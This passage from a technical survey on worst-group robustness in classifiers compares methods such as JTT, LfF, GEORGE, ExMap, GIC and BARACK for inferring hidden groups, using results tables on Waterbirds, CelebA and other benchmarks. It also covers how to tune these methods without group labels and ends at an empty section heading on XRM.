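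The losses during training differed too. In the harmful case, the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only once the loss on the other images was close to zero. In the harmless case, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. An error set would then contain little information about the groups, but the model would also need little correction. Emphasising mistakes can still hurt performance when the core feature is the easy one. In Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR test, LfF scored about six points below ERM. The labels disagreed with colour, the core feature, in 15% of the training images, so LfF was probably giving extra weight to noise.

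LfF trains its first and final models side by side, updating both on every batch. To keep the first model biased, it replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with generalised cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, cross-entropy is $\text{CE} = -\log p$, and the generalised version is

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla\,\text{GCE} = p^{\,q}\,\nabla\,\text{CE}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

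As $q$ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = 0.5$, the value Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, an example with $p = 0.9$ has 95% of the influence on the parameters that it would have under cross-entropy, while one with $p = 0.01$ has only 10%. The first model therefore learns mostly from examples it already gets right and is slow to learn the exceptions.

The final model uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty for the first model $f_B$ and the final model $f_D$:

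$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

Suppose the final model still gives every bird a probability of 0.5 of being a waterbird. If the first model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05, that image's weight is 3.00/(3.00 + 0.69) = 0.81. If it gives a waterbird on water a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.69) = 0.07. The bird on land then counts about 12 times as much as the one on water.

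LfF raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 50.3% to 74.0%, but the final model scored only 49.9% when Nam and colleagues trained the first model with ordinary cross-entropy instead. This first model had partly learned to recognise the digits, so the exceptions no longer stood out clearly by their losses. JTT also trains its first model with ordinary cross-entropy, but avoids this problem by stopping that model's training early.

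Nam and colleagues also tried LfF on photographs of six actions. The training images showed each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images showed it elsewhere. LfF raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%.

### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues also included LfF and JTT in their comparison of ERM, CVaR DRO and Group DRO, and tuned them in the same way. The last column here, calculated from their results, gives JTT's gain over ERM as a share of Group DRO's gain.

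| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Share of gap closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

Across four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, without group labels on the training data. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than ERM's, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%. Group DRO, which uses the true groups, kept 92.9% on CelebA, so it lost less average accuracy there than JTT, which guesses them.

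The size of JTT's gain depends on the ERM baseline. Against Idrissi and colleagues' stronger ERM models, JTT would be ahead by less than two points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Garg and colleagues still list JTT's original scores on both datasets for comparison in their 2026 results table.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues did not list the contents of the Waterbirds error set, but we can estimate its size from the recall and precision they report. The set contained 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land (recall), or 49 images. These made up 19.1% of the set (precision), so the set had 49/0.191 ≈ 257 images.

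Liu and colleagues report the other groups' enrichment, which is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Landbirds on water have an enrichment of 6.97 and make up 3.8% of the training data, so they account for about 6.97 × 0.038 × 257 ≈ 68 of the 257 images in the error set. The same calculation gives the other two counts, using enrichments of 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land.

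The final model then saw each of these images $\lambda = 100$ times per pass. For waterbirds on land, this makes 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907 images. Apart from the original group sizes and their shares, the figures in this table are derived arithmetic and could be off by a few images in the error set:

| Group | Training images | In error set | Share of group in error set | Images after upweighting | Share of data before | Share of data after |
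|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 37% | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Total | 4,795 | 257 | 5.4% | 30,238 | 100% | 100% |

Only 117 of the 257 images, or 46%, come from the minority groups. Garg and colleagues derive a formula for this share, assuming that the first model follows the spurious attribute except in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of cases:

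$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-r)}{\epsilon r + (1-\epsilon)(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the formula predicts 72% for Waterbirds. It treats the two kinds of bird alike, but JTT's first model misclassified 13% of waterbirds on water and almost no landbirds on land, and 185 of its 257 errors were waterbirds. The model followed the background, but it also favoured "landbird", the label of 77% of the training images. Liu and colleagues also suspect label imbalance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the landbird majority in Waterbirds acts as a second shortcut.

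Upweighting this mixed set still makes the background much less useful for prediction. Waterbirds now make up 68% of the weighted images with water and 56% of those with land, compared with 85% and 1.6% before. A model that used only the background could do no better than predict "waterbird" every time. Low precision therefore did little harm here. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar result on Waterbirds with a different flagging method. The method flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that upweighting a majority image does little harm, so missing a minority image matters more. This result comes from a single run on one dataset.

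On the other datasets, the worst group makes up an even smaller share of the error set:

- On CelebA, the set caught 94.7% of blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of it. Blond women, at an enrichment of 5.42, accounted for roughly three-quarters.
- On CivilComments, toxic comments had an enrichment of about 8.5 whichever identity they mentioned, while every non-toxic group was below 0.1. The set was close to a list of toxic comments, so JTT was mostly balancing the two labels. Liu and colleagues note that balancing labels alone gives about the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO on this dataset.
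- On MultiNLI, the set caught 67.1% of the worst group with a precision of 2.2%. These figures imply that it contained about 30% of the training data. Such a broad set singles out the worst group poorly, which may explain why JTT gained least here.

### Changing the error set

Liu and colleagues altered the Waterbirds error set to find out which of its properties mattered. In one test, they replaced every image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%. The final model evidently benefits from the set's mix of groups, and the choice of images within each group matters little.

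A looser swap did much more damage. It replaced majority images with random majority images of either kind of bird, and did the same for minority images. The damage was probably greater because 77% of the majority images in Waterbirds are landbirds on land. By the same calculation, the 140 majority images in the set would then include only about 32 waterbirds on water, down from 136.

In another test, they removed the waterbirds on water from the upweighted examples. These images look like false alarms because the background points to the right label, but worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without them. If the upweighting factor stayed at 100, waterbirds would have made up only 13% of the images with water but still 56% of those with land, so the background would again have helped predict the label, this time in the opposite direction.

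Upweighting only the true minority groups, identified from human labels, gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. Both are well below JTT's results, even though JTT uses a model's mistakes to estimate which examples to upweight. This suggests that a method with only one weight to set should not try to isolate the minority groups perfectly when the classes are also imbalanced. It doesn't show that estimates are better than true group labels, since a researcher with those labels can weight all four groups separately.

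The last test, mentioned earlier in connection with CVaR DRO, recomputed the error set from the final model's own mistakes during its training. The full results were:

| Error set recomputed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every 10 passes | 77.1% |
| Every 20 passes | 72.1% |
| Every 30 passes | 86.8% |
| Every 50 passes | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% |

Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that changing the error set frequently does harm. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical, because recomputing it every 30 or 50 passes worked at least as well as keeping it fixed. One plausible cause of the harm is that minority images leave the set as soon as the final model gets them right, and so lose their extra weight before the model has learned the core feature securely.

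### When the two features are learned together

Waterbirds is a favourable case for the recipe. Qiu and colleagues argue that the common benchmarks all have spurious features much simpler than the core ones, so networks learn the two in separate phases. They built harder datasets in which the features were closer in difficulty, and found that networks learned both at once. They measured the overlap between JTT's error sets and the true minority as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. This overlap stayed below 0.5 however long the first model trained, and upweighting the inferred minority did not improve worst-group accuracy.

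The same score for the reconstructed Waterbirds set is only 117/380, or 0.31, yet JTT gained 14 points there. Overlap with the minority therefore does not fully measure an error set's value. The Waterbirds set also corrected a shortage of waterbirds, whereas Qiu and colleagues' synthetic data had no such shortage because the two labels were equally common.

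## Can hidden groups be inferred more accurately than from mistakes alone?

An error set mixes minority-group examples with examples that are mislabelled, hard to classify or from rare classes. On Waterbirds, JTT's error set missed about half of the minority images, and more than half of the images it contained came from majority groups. Other signals can give better guesses of group membership, but these are useful only if they improve the final model. Several papers report both the guesses and the final accuracy.

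### Clustering what the first model has learned

A network trained only on coarse class labels often learns features that also separate finer categories. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains a first model by ERM, uses that model's features to cluster the examples within each class, and then trains a final model with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Unlike JTT, it can find a group that the first model already classifies correctly.

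In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) found that GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 60.6% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 39.7% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with true group labels reached 90.9% and 89.3%. GEORGE came closer to Group DRO on U-CIFAR10, where the task is to tell animals from vehicles and the training set keeps only 5% of the aeroplanes. It scored 93.4%, compared with 88.4% for ERM and 97.0% for Group DRO, though its results varied widely between runs.

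Clusters follow whatever varies most in the features. An aeroplane differs from a truck in almost every respect, but two blond celebrities can differ in many ways besides gender. The choice of features therefore matters a great deal, as Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, found. They clustered images by Gram matrices, which researchers had used to copy the style of one picture onto another. If $\phi_l$ holds the activations of layer $l$ at $M_l$ positions in the image, its Gram matrix is

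$$G_l = \frac{1}{M_l}\,\phi_l^{\top}\phi_l$$

Each entry measures how strongly two of the layer's channels respond in the same places. Averaging over positions discards the layout of the image and keeps its textures and colours, which suits a spurious attribute such as a background. With Group DRO as the second stage, the accuracies were:

| Features clustered | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | COCO-on-Places, shifted test set |
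|---|---|---|---|
| Last feature layer of a ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 53.7% | 71.6% |
| Mean and variance of each channel, VGG-19 | 85.3% | 69.8% | 71.4% |
| Gram matrices, VGG-19 | 85.3% | 77.9% | 72.4% |

The first row is identical to GEORGE's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA in Sohoni and colleagues' table, so it may not come from a new run in which only the features changed. Clustering hardly helped on COCO-on-Places, which pastes objects onto several kinds of scene. ERM scored 71.9% and Group DRO with true group labels scored 79.0%.

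On Waterbirds, the best Gram clusters matched the true groups for 93.4% of validation images, and the final model scored 85.3%, compared with 83.9% for Group DRO with true labels. Roburin and colleagues suggest that some of the human labels are misleading, since a "water" scene can be mostly trees, and they may be right. But the result doesn't show that inferred groups beat true labels in a well-tuned model, because Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 90.5% with true labels by adding a term for group size.

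*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters explanations of the first model's predictions instead of the model's features. It produces these explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and works back through the network, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs according to their contributions, until every pixel has a score. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the prediction, and leaves out features that the model computed but did not use. ExMap clusters the heatmaps of all classes together and then splits each cluster by class label.

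The main experiments made pseudo-labels for the validation set and used them for last-layer retraining, which refits only the network's final linear classifier. Chakraborty and colleagues also gave GEORGE's clusters to the same second stage, so we can separate the effect of the guesses from the effect of the retraining:

| Source of groups | Second stage | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Group DRO | 76.2% | 53.7% |
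| GEORGE | Last-layer retraining | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| ExMap | Last-layer retraining | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Human labels | Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 86.9% |

Changing the second stage added 15.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.6 on CelebA, while switching from features to heatmaps added about one point on each. Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from retraining on the validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. That can't explain the gain on CelebA, whose validation set has only 182 blond men.

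Heatmaps helped more when there were two spurious attributes. UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars in which the background and a nearby object usually both match the type of car. When neither matched, Chakraborty and colleagues found that ERM's accuracy fell by 69.0 points. The drop was 63.4 points with GEORGE's clusters, 30.7 with ExMap's and 14.2 with human labels for both attributes.

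ExMap's final model still performed poorly on bird photographs that also contained people or other birds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, the earlier heatmap-clustering method that inspired ExMap's clustering step. SpRAy's labels for minority groups were often inaccurate, with only 20% correct in the worst case. Correction methods usually worked worse with these labels than with the true ones.

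### Comparing two datasets

Clustering doesn't distinguish a spurious attribute from any other difference between examples. GIC (group inference via data comparison) looks for an attribute with two properties: it predicts the label well in the training data, and its relation to the label changes in a second dataset. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a small classifier on a network's features to output a guess $\hat a$ at the attribute. Its ideal objective is

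$$\max\ I(y;\hat a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\big)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the guess reveals about the label in the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is weighted by the constant $\gamma$ and measures how much the label's distribution given the guess differs between the training and comparison data.

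Waterbirds shows why the objective needs both terms. If the guess follows the bird perfectly, the mutual information is 0.54 and the divergence is zero, because the bird determines the label in both datasets. If the guess follows the background, and the comparison data is the balanced validation set, both terms are 0.37. Mutual information alone would therefore favour the bird. At $\gamma = 10$, the value Han and Zou chose for this dataset, the background scores 0.37 + 10 × 0.37 = 4.1, while the bird still scores 0.54.

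Mutual information is hard to estimate, so in practice GIC minimises the cross-entropy between guess and label minus the weighted divergence. If the comparison data has no class labels, GIC compares the distribution of the image features instead, which gives a lower bound on the same divergence.

The second dataset provides the kind of side information that Lin and colleagues' theorem requires, but it helps only if its mix of groups differs from the training set's. CelebA's validation set has almost the same mix as its training set. Han and Zou accept that if the mixes are identical, the second term does not favour the spurious attribute over the core feature. They think GIC still works in such cases because networks tend to learn the spurious attribute first, which is the assumption behind JTT. When they changed the mix of groups in CelebA's comparison data, larger differences from the training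 set gave better final models.

Resampling the available examples according to a first model's mistakes is another way to build comparison data. It worked nearly as well on three benchmarks. However, resampling adds no information about which feature is spurious, so this version depends on the first model's mistakes being informative.

To test the guesses, Han and Zou fed them into four kinds of retraining. One was a version of mixup, which blends pairs of images that share a label but differ in the guessed attribute, or the reverse. The worst-group accuracies were:

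| Second stage | Waterbirds, groups from mistakes | Waterbirds, groups from GIC | CelebA, groups from mistakes | CelebA, groups from GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 79.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| Upsampling | 83.8% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 89.4% |

GIC outperformed using mistakes alone in all eight comparisons, although its lead with upsampling on Waterbirds is within the noise. With GIC's groups held fixed, the choice of second stage changed accuracy by 6.1 points on Waterbirds and 7.3 on CelebA, at least as much as GIC's average gain over using mistakes. All these runs used group labels on the validation data to decide when to stop training.

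GIC's errors are related to appearance. On CelebA, 91.7% of the misclassified images that Han and Zou describe were women with short hair whom GIC labelled as men, and the rest were men with long hair. Han and Zou argue that such errors harm resampling, because blond women end up in the guessed group of blond men, but help mixup, because it then pairs images that look more different. They offer this as a reason why GIC with mixup outperformed mixup with true labels. However, it did so only on CelebA, by 89.4% to 89.3%, and did worse on the other three datasets, so there is little advantage to explain.

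### Learning from a few group labels

If a team knows the spurious attribute, it can label a few examples and train a classifier to guess the rest. Researchers can then vary the quality of the guesses and measure the effect on the final model, though this approach doesn't help when nobody has identified the attribute. In BARACK, Sohoni and colleagues trained such a group classifier on as few as eight labelled examples per group, pseudo-labelled the remaining training data, and ran Group DRO.

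They also proved a bound on the cost of wrong guesses. If the group classifier's error rate is at most $r$ in every group, and the rarest group makes up a share $q$ of the population, then with high probability

$$L_{\text{wg}}(\hat f) \le L_{\text{wg}}^{*} + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{wg}}^{*}$ is the lowest worst-group loss any model of the chosen type can reach, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Even a low error rate can loosen this bound considerably, because a small fraction of a large group can outnumber a small group. On Waterbirds the rarest group is 1.2% of the training data, so an error rate of 8.5% makes $r/q$ about 7, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

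The final models did much better than this suggests. The results below use 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 for validation. In U-MNIST, the task is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the dataset includes only 5% of the eights.

| Dataset | Group classifier, worst group | ERM | BARACK | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.5% | 60.6% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
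| CelebA | 85.9% | 39.7% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | 87.7% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| U-CIFAR10 | 67.9% | 88.4% | 94.5% | 97.0% |

On U-CIFAR10, the group classifier misclassified almost a third of the examples in its worst group, yet the final model closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Sohoni and colleagues suspected that errors do little harm if they are close to random within each group. They tested this by randomly corrupting the true group labels, matching BARACK's rates of confusion between groups. In most settings, Group DRO did about as well with these labels as with BARACK's guesses. On U-MNIST with few labelled examples, BARACK's guesses gave worse results than the random errors, so some of its mistakes there were systematic.

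Better guesses about the groups improved the final model, but by much less than the guesses improved. When Sohoni and colleagues added unlabelled images to the group classifier's training on U-CIFAR10, with eight labels per group, its worst-group accuracy rose from 42.9% to 83.7%. The final model's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.4% to 94.0%.

The kind of errors a group classifier makes can matter more than how many it makes. BARACK's group classifier receives the class label, so on U-CIFAR10 it never places an animal in a vehicle group. Without the label, the classifier's worst-group accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 points, but the final model's fell by 8 to 11. A likely reason is that some of the guessed groups then mixed the two classes.

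*Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), or SSA, also uses unlabelled images to train its predictor. It divides the unlabelled training set into several parts and pseudo-labels each part with a predictor trained on the other parts and some of the labelled data. The predictor learns only from pseudo-labels that pass a confidence threshold, which is set separately for each group. Group DRO then trains the final model.

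Both methods give each example a single group, however unsure the predictor is. A bird on a muddy shore may have a 60% chance of being on water, but a hard label treats it as certain. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the probabilities. With $Q_{ig}$ for the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$ for the group's expected size, their method minimises

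$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}$$

If the bird on the shore is a waterbird, it counts as 0.6 of an example in one waterbird group and 0.4 in the other. When every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Group DRO with the size adjustment. Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft groups made by the same predictors:

| Data used to train the attribute predictor | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
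|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of the validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Validation set plus unlabelled training data | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 5% of the validation set plus unlabelled training data | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Soft groups improved results by one to three points in seven of the eight comparisons. On Waterbirds, 5% of the validation set is about 60 images, perhaps seven of them waterbirds on land. With soft groups, using so few labels lowered the score by less than two points. The best soft-group results are roughly level with those of Group DRO trained with true group labels on the full training set, which scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA.

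### A signal that survives training

JTT and GramClust (Roburin and colleagues' method) both stop training the first model early, before it memorises the exceptions. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* instead lets the model memorise them and uses this to identify them. The trained model fits each exception separately but fits the majority with a shared rule, so a slight change to an image should disrupt the fit more easily for an exception.

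The test blurs every training image and checks whether the prediction changes. This splits each class into two pseudo-groups, images whose prediction changed and the rest. Training of the final model restarts from the same pretrained network and samples all four pseudo-groups equally often.

On Waterbirds, the blur flipped predictions for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. It caught a larger share of the minority than JTT's error set did, 70% against about 49%, but only 37% of the flagged images were minority examples, against JTT's 46%. Retraining with the true groups shows how much these errors cost:

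| Test accuracy | ERM | Groups from blurring | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* treats false alarms as nearly harmless, but landbirds on water gained only about a quarter as much as they did with true group labels. The flagging rates may explain the shortfall. About 255 of the flagged landbirds were on land and 130 on water, so landbirds on water made up only about 9% of the rebalanced data, compared with 25% if the true groups had been used. Waterbirds still accounted for about 81% of the rebalanced images with water and 24% of those with land, so the background remained a useful clue to the label.

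The experiment used only one blur strength. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps coarse colour, which suits a dataset where the spurious attribute is a large stretch of water. A small spurious attribute, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, might need a different perturbation, and choosing one would require some idea of what the attribute is.

### Keeping the guessed groups in the final model

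All the methods so far discard the guessed groups once the final model is trained. In June 2026, Garg and colleagues proposed neural classification trees, which keep them as part of the model. The tree starts with one output for each class. After a round of training, each class splits into an "easy" leaf for examples the model got right and a "hard" leaf for those it got wrong. The network then learns to predict the leaf, and the process can repeat. If $\ell_i$ is the number of the leaf that holds example $i$, the next round assigns it to

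$$\ell_i' = 2\ell_i + d_i$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. For a new image, the highest-scoring leaf gives both the class and a guess at whether the image belongs to an easy or a hard group.

After one split on Waterbirds, the hard leaves contained 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. The easy leaves contained 92.3% of landbirds on land and 89.5% of waterbirds on water. Even at these rates, the majority groups are so large that they could outnumber the minority groups in the hard leaves. At the training set's proportions, the hard landbird leaf would contain about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 on land.

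Garg and colleagues compared the final models with earlier methods that use no group labels, taking many of the baseline scores from previous papers:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% |
| ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% |
| Neural classification tree | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% |

On CelebA, the tree had the best worst-group accuracy of the four, but its average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 91.8% for ExMap. On U-MNIST, one hard leaf contained 71.4% of the rare eights, but the tree's worst-group accuracy was no better than ERM's.

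Garg and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model, separate classifiers for the easy and hard groups can have a lower worst-case error than any single classifier. When the spurious signal is twice as strong as the core one, the difference is 14.6 percentage points. The comparison assumes that each example reaches the right classifier, whereas the tree assigns examples to leaves using the image alone. The leaves still come from mistakes, so the tree will not isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn. Severe class imbalance makes minorities even harder to isolate, because even a low error rate in a very large class can fill a hard leaf with majority examples.

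## Can these methods be tuned without any group labels?

Most two-stage methods train without group labels but still tune their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Tuning instead by worst-class accuracy, or by worst-group accuracy on guessed validation groups, has done well on the standard benchmarks.

### What the validation labels contribute

Liu and colleagues tested this dependence by retuning three methods for average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The worst-group test accuracies were:

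| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, JTT scores below even ordinary ERM tuned with them, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty and longer training, which empty JTT's error set. Pezeshki and colleagues show that on Waterbirds, earlier methods for guessing groups reached 79% if the first model stopped training at exactly the right moment, but 68% without early stopping.

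A small number of labels can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, JTT scored 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it scored 82.2% with a twentieth, or 993 images, slightly more than with the full set. The Waterbirds result benefits from a balanced validation set, in which 119 images include about 13 waterbirds on land. The CelebA sample probably contained only about nine blond men, so the good result may be partly luck.

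Recent papers still depend on these labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. Garg and colleagues call JTT and EIIL "validation-group-supervised" in their 2026 comparison. They tune their own classification tree on a worst-group accuracy computed from guessed groups.

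### Twenty algorithms without group labels

The broadest test of this setting is Yang and colleagues' benchmark in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models, covering 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on the validation set and repeated the training with three random seeds.

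When neither the training data nor the validation data has group labels, methods designed for groups treat each class as a group, and worst-class accuracy decides which settings win. Some of the resulting worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 13.7% | 52.9% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5% | 60.2% | 50.2% | 57.8% |
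| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO, classes as groups | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Classifier re-training (CRT) | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

JTT matches ERM on average only because of CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. Over the other 11 datasets, ERM averages 61.5% and JTT 60.1%. The methods at the bottom of the table did best, and they don't guess at hidden groups. CRT trains a network by ERM, keeps its features fixed and refits the final classifier on equal numbers of examples from each class. DFR also refits the final classifier, but on validation data.

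DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds is probably due largely to that validation data. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in that data, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, without any group labels. CRT balances the classes but not the backgrounds, and scored 76.3%. On the other datasets, CRT averages 65.1% and DFR 64.2%.

The gains over ERM were consistent only where the main problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. They were small where some attributes were rare, and almost zero on datasets whose test attributes were missing from training.

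### Choosing by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues also tested worst-class accuracy directly as a rule for when to stop training. For each run, they compared the model chosen by the rule with the one chosen by an oracle, which picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle on six datasets. The second column shows class imbalance, measured as the difference between the shares of the most common and least common classes.

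| Dataset | Class imbalance | Loss, worst-class accuracy | Loss, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | 0.81 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 0.65 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.20 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

The losses averaged 2.4 and 10.2 points over all 12 datasets. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy for all tuning decisions, the algorithms lost less than two points on average compared with tuning on human group labels.

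Most of the rule's advantage in this table comes from the four datasets with very unequal classes. A model can do badly on a rare class and still have a high average accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal, the two rules perform about equally well.

Class is a poor stand-in for group when the minority is a small part of its class. The accuracy $A_y$ on class $y$ is a weighted average of the accuracies $A_{y,a}$ of its groups:

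$$A_y = \sum_a P(a \mid y)\,A_{y,a}$$

In the Waterbirds validation set, half of all waterbirds are on land, so a 40-point drop in accuracy on that group lowers accuracy on the class by 20 points. In CelebA, blond men are only about 6% of blond people in the training data, and the validation set has nearly the same mix. A 40-point drop on blond men therefore lowers accuracy on the class by little more than two points, which is easy to miss. This fits the rule's losses of 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 5.0 on CelebA. Its largest loss, 6.9 points, was on CXRMultisite, where 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one source of X-rays and 90% of the healthy patients from another, so the minority is a tenth of each class.

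The worst-class accuracy rule fails completely when the spurious attribute affects every class equally. In Lin and colleagues' coloured digits, a model that follows colour is right for 85% of the pooled images in each class, while a model that follows shape is right for 75%. The colour model therefore has the higher worst-class accuracy whether or not colour is the core feature. The rule is still easy to apply and needs few resources, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it wherever group labels are missing.

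### Guessing the groups in the validation data

A biased first model can supply groups for validation as well as for training. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts the validation examples by their true label $y$ and the label $y_{\text{bias}}$ that a biased model predicts. With $K$ classes this makes $K^2$ cells. The criterion is the final model's average accuracy over the cells:

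$$\text{BalAcc}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,y_{\text{bias}}} \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on cell } (y, y_{\text{bias}})$$

If the biased model relies on the background in Waterbirds, the cell of waterbirds it classifies as landbirds contains mostly waterbirds on land. Each cell has equal weight in the average accuracy, however few images it contains. Using the lowest cell accuracy instead of the average worked better on tasks with few classes.

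The criterion can only be as good as the biased model's guesses. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the model with the highest average accuracy over the true validation groups also generalised best on the Follicles dataset. When SpRAy's heatmap clusters supplied the groups, validation accuracy no longer predicted test accuracy, and selection was about as good as picking a model at random. The study suggests that SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation.

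The biased model also needs tuning. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, the settings to tune include how long to train the biased model, and the validation criterion depends on that model. A method that uses no group labels at all therefore needs a separate rule for choosing the biased model.

### How XRM works

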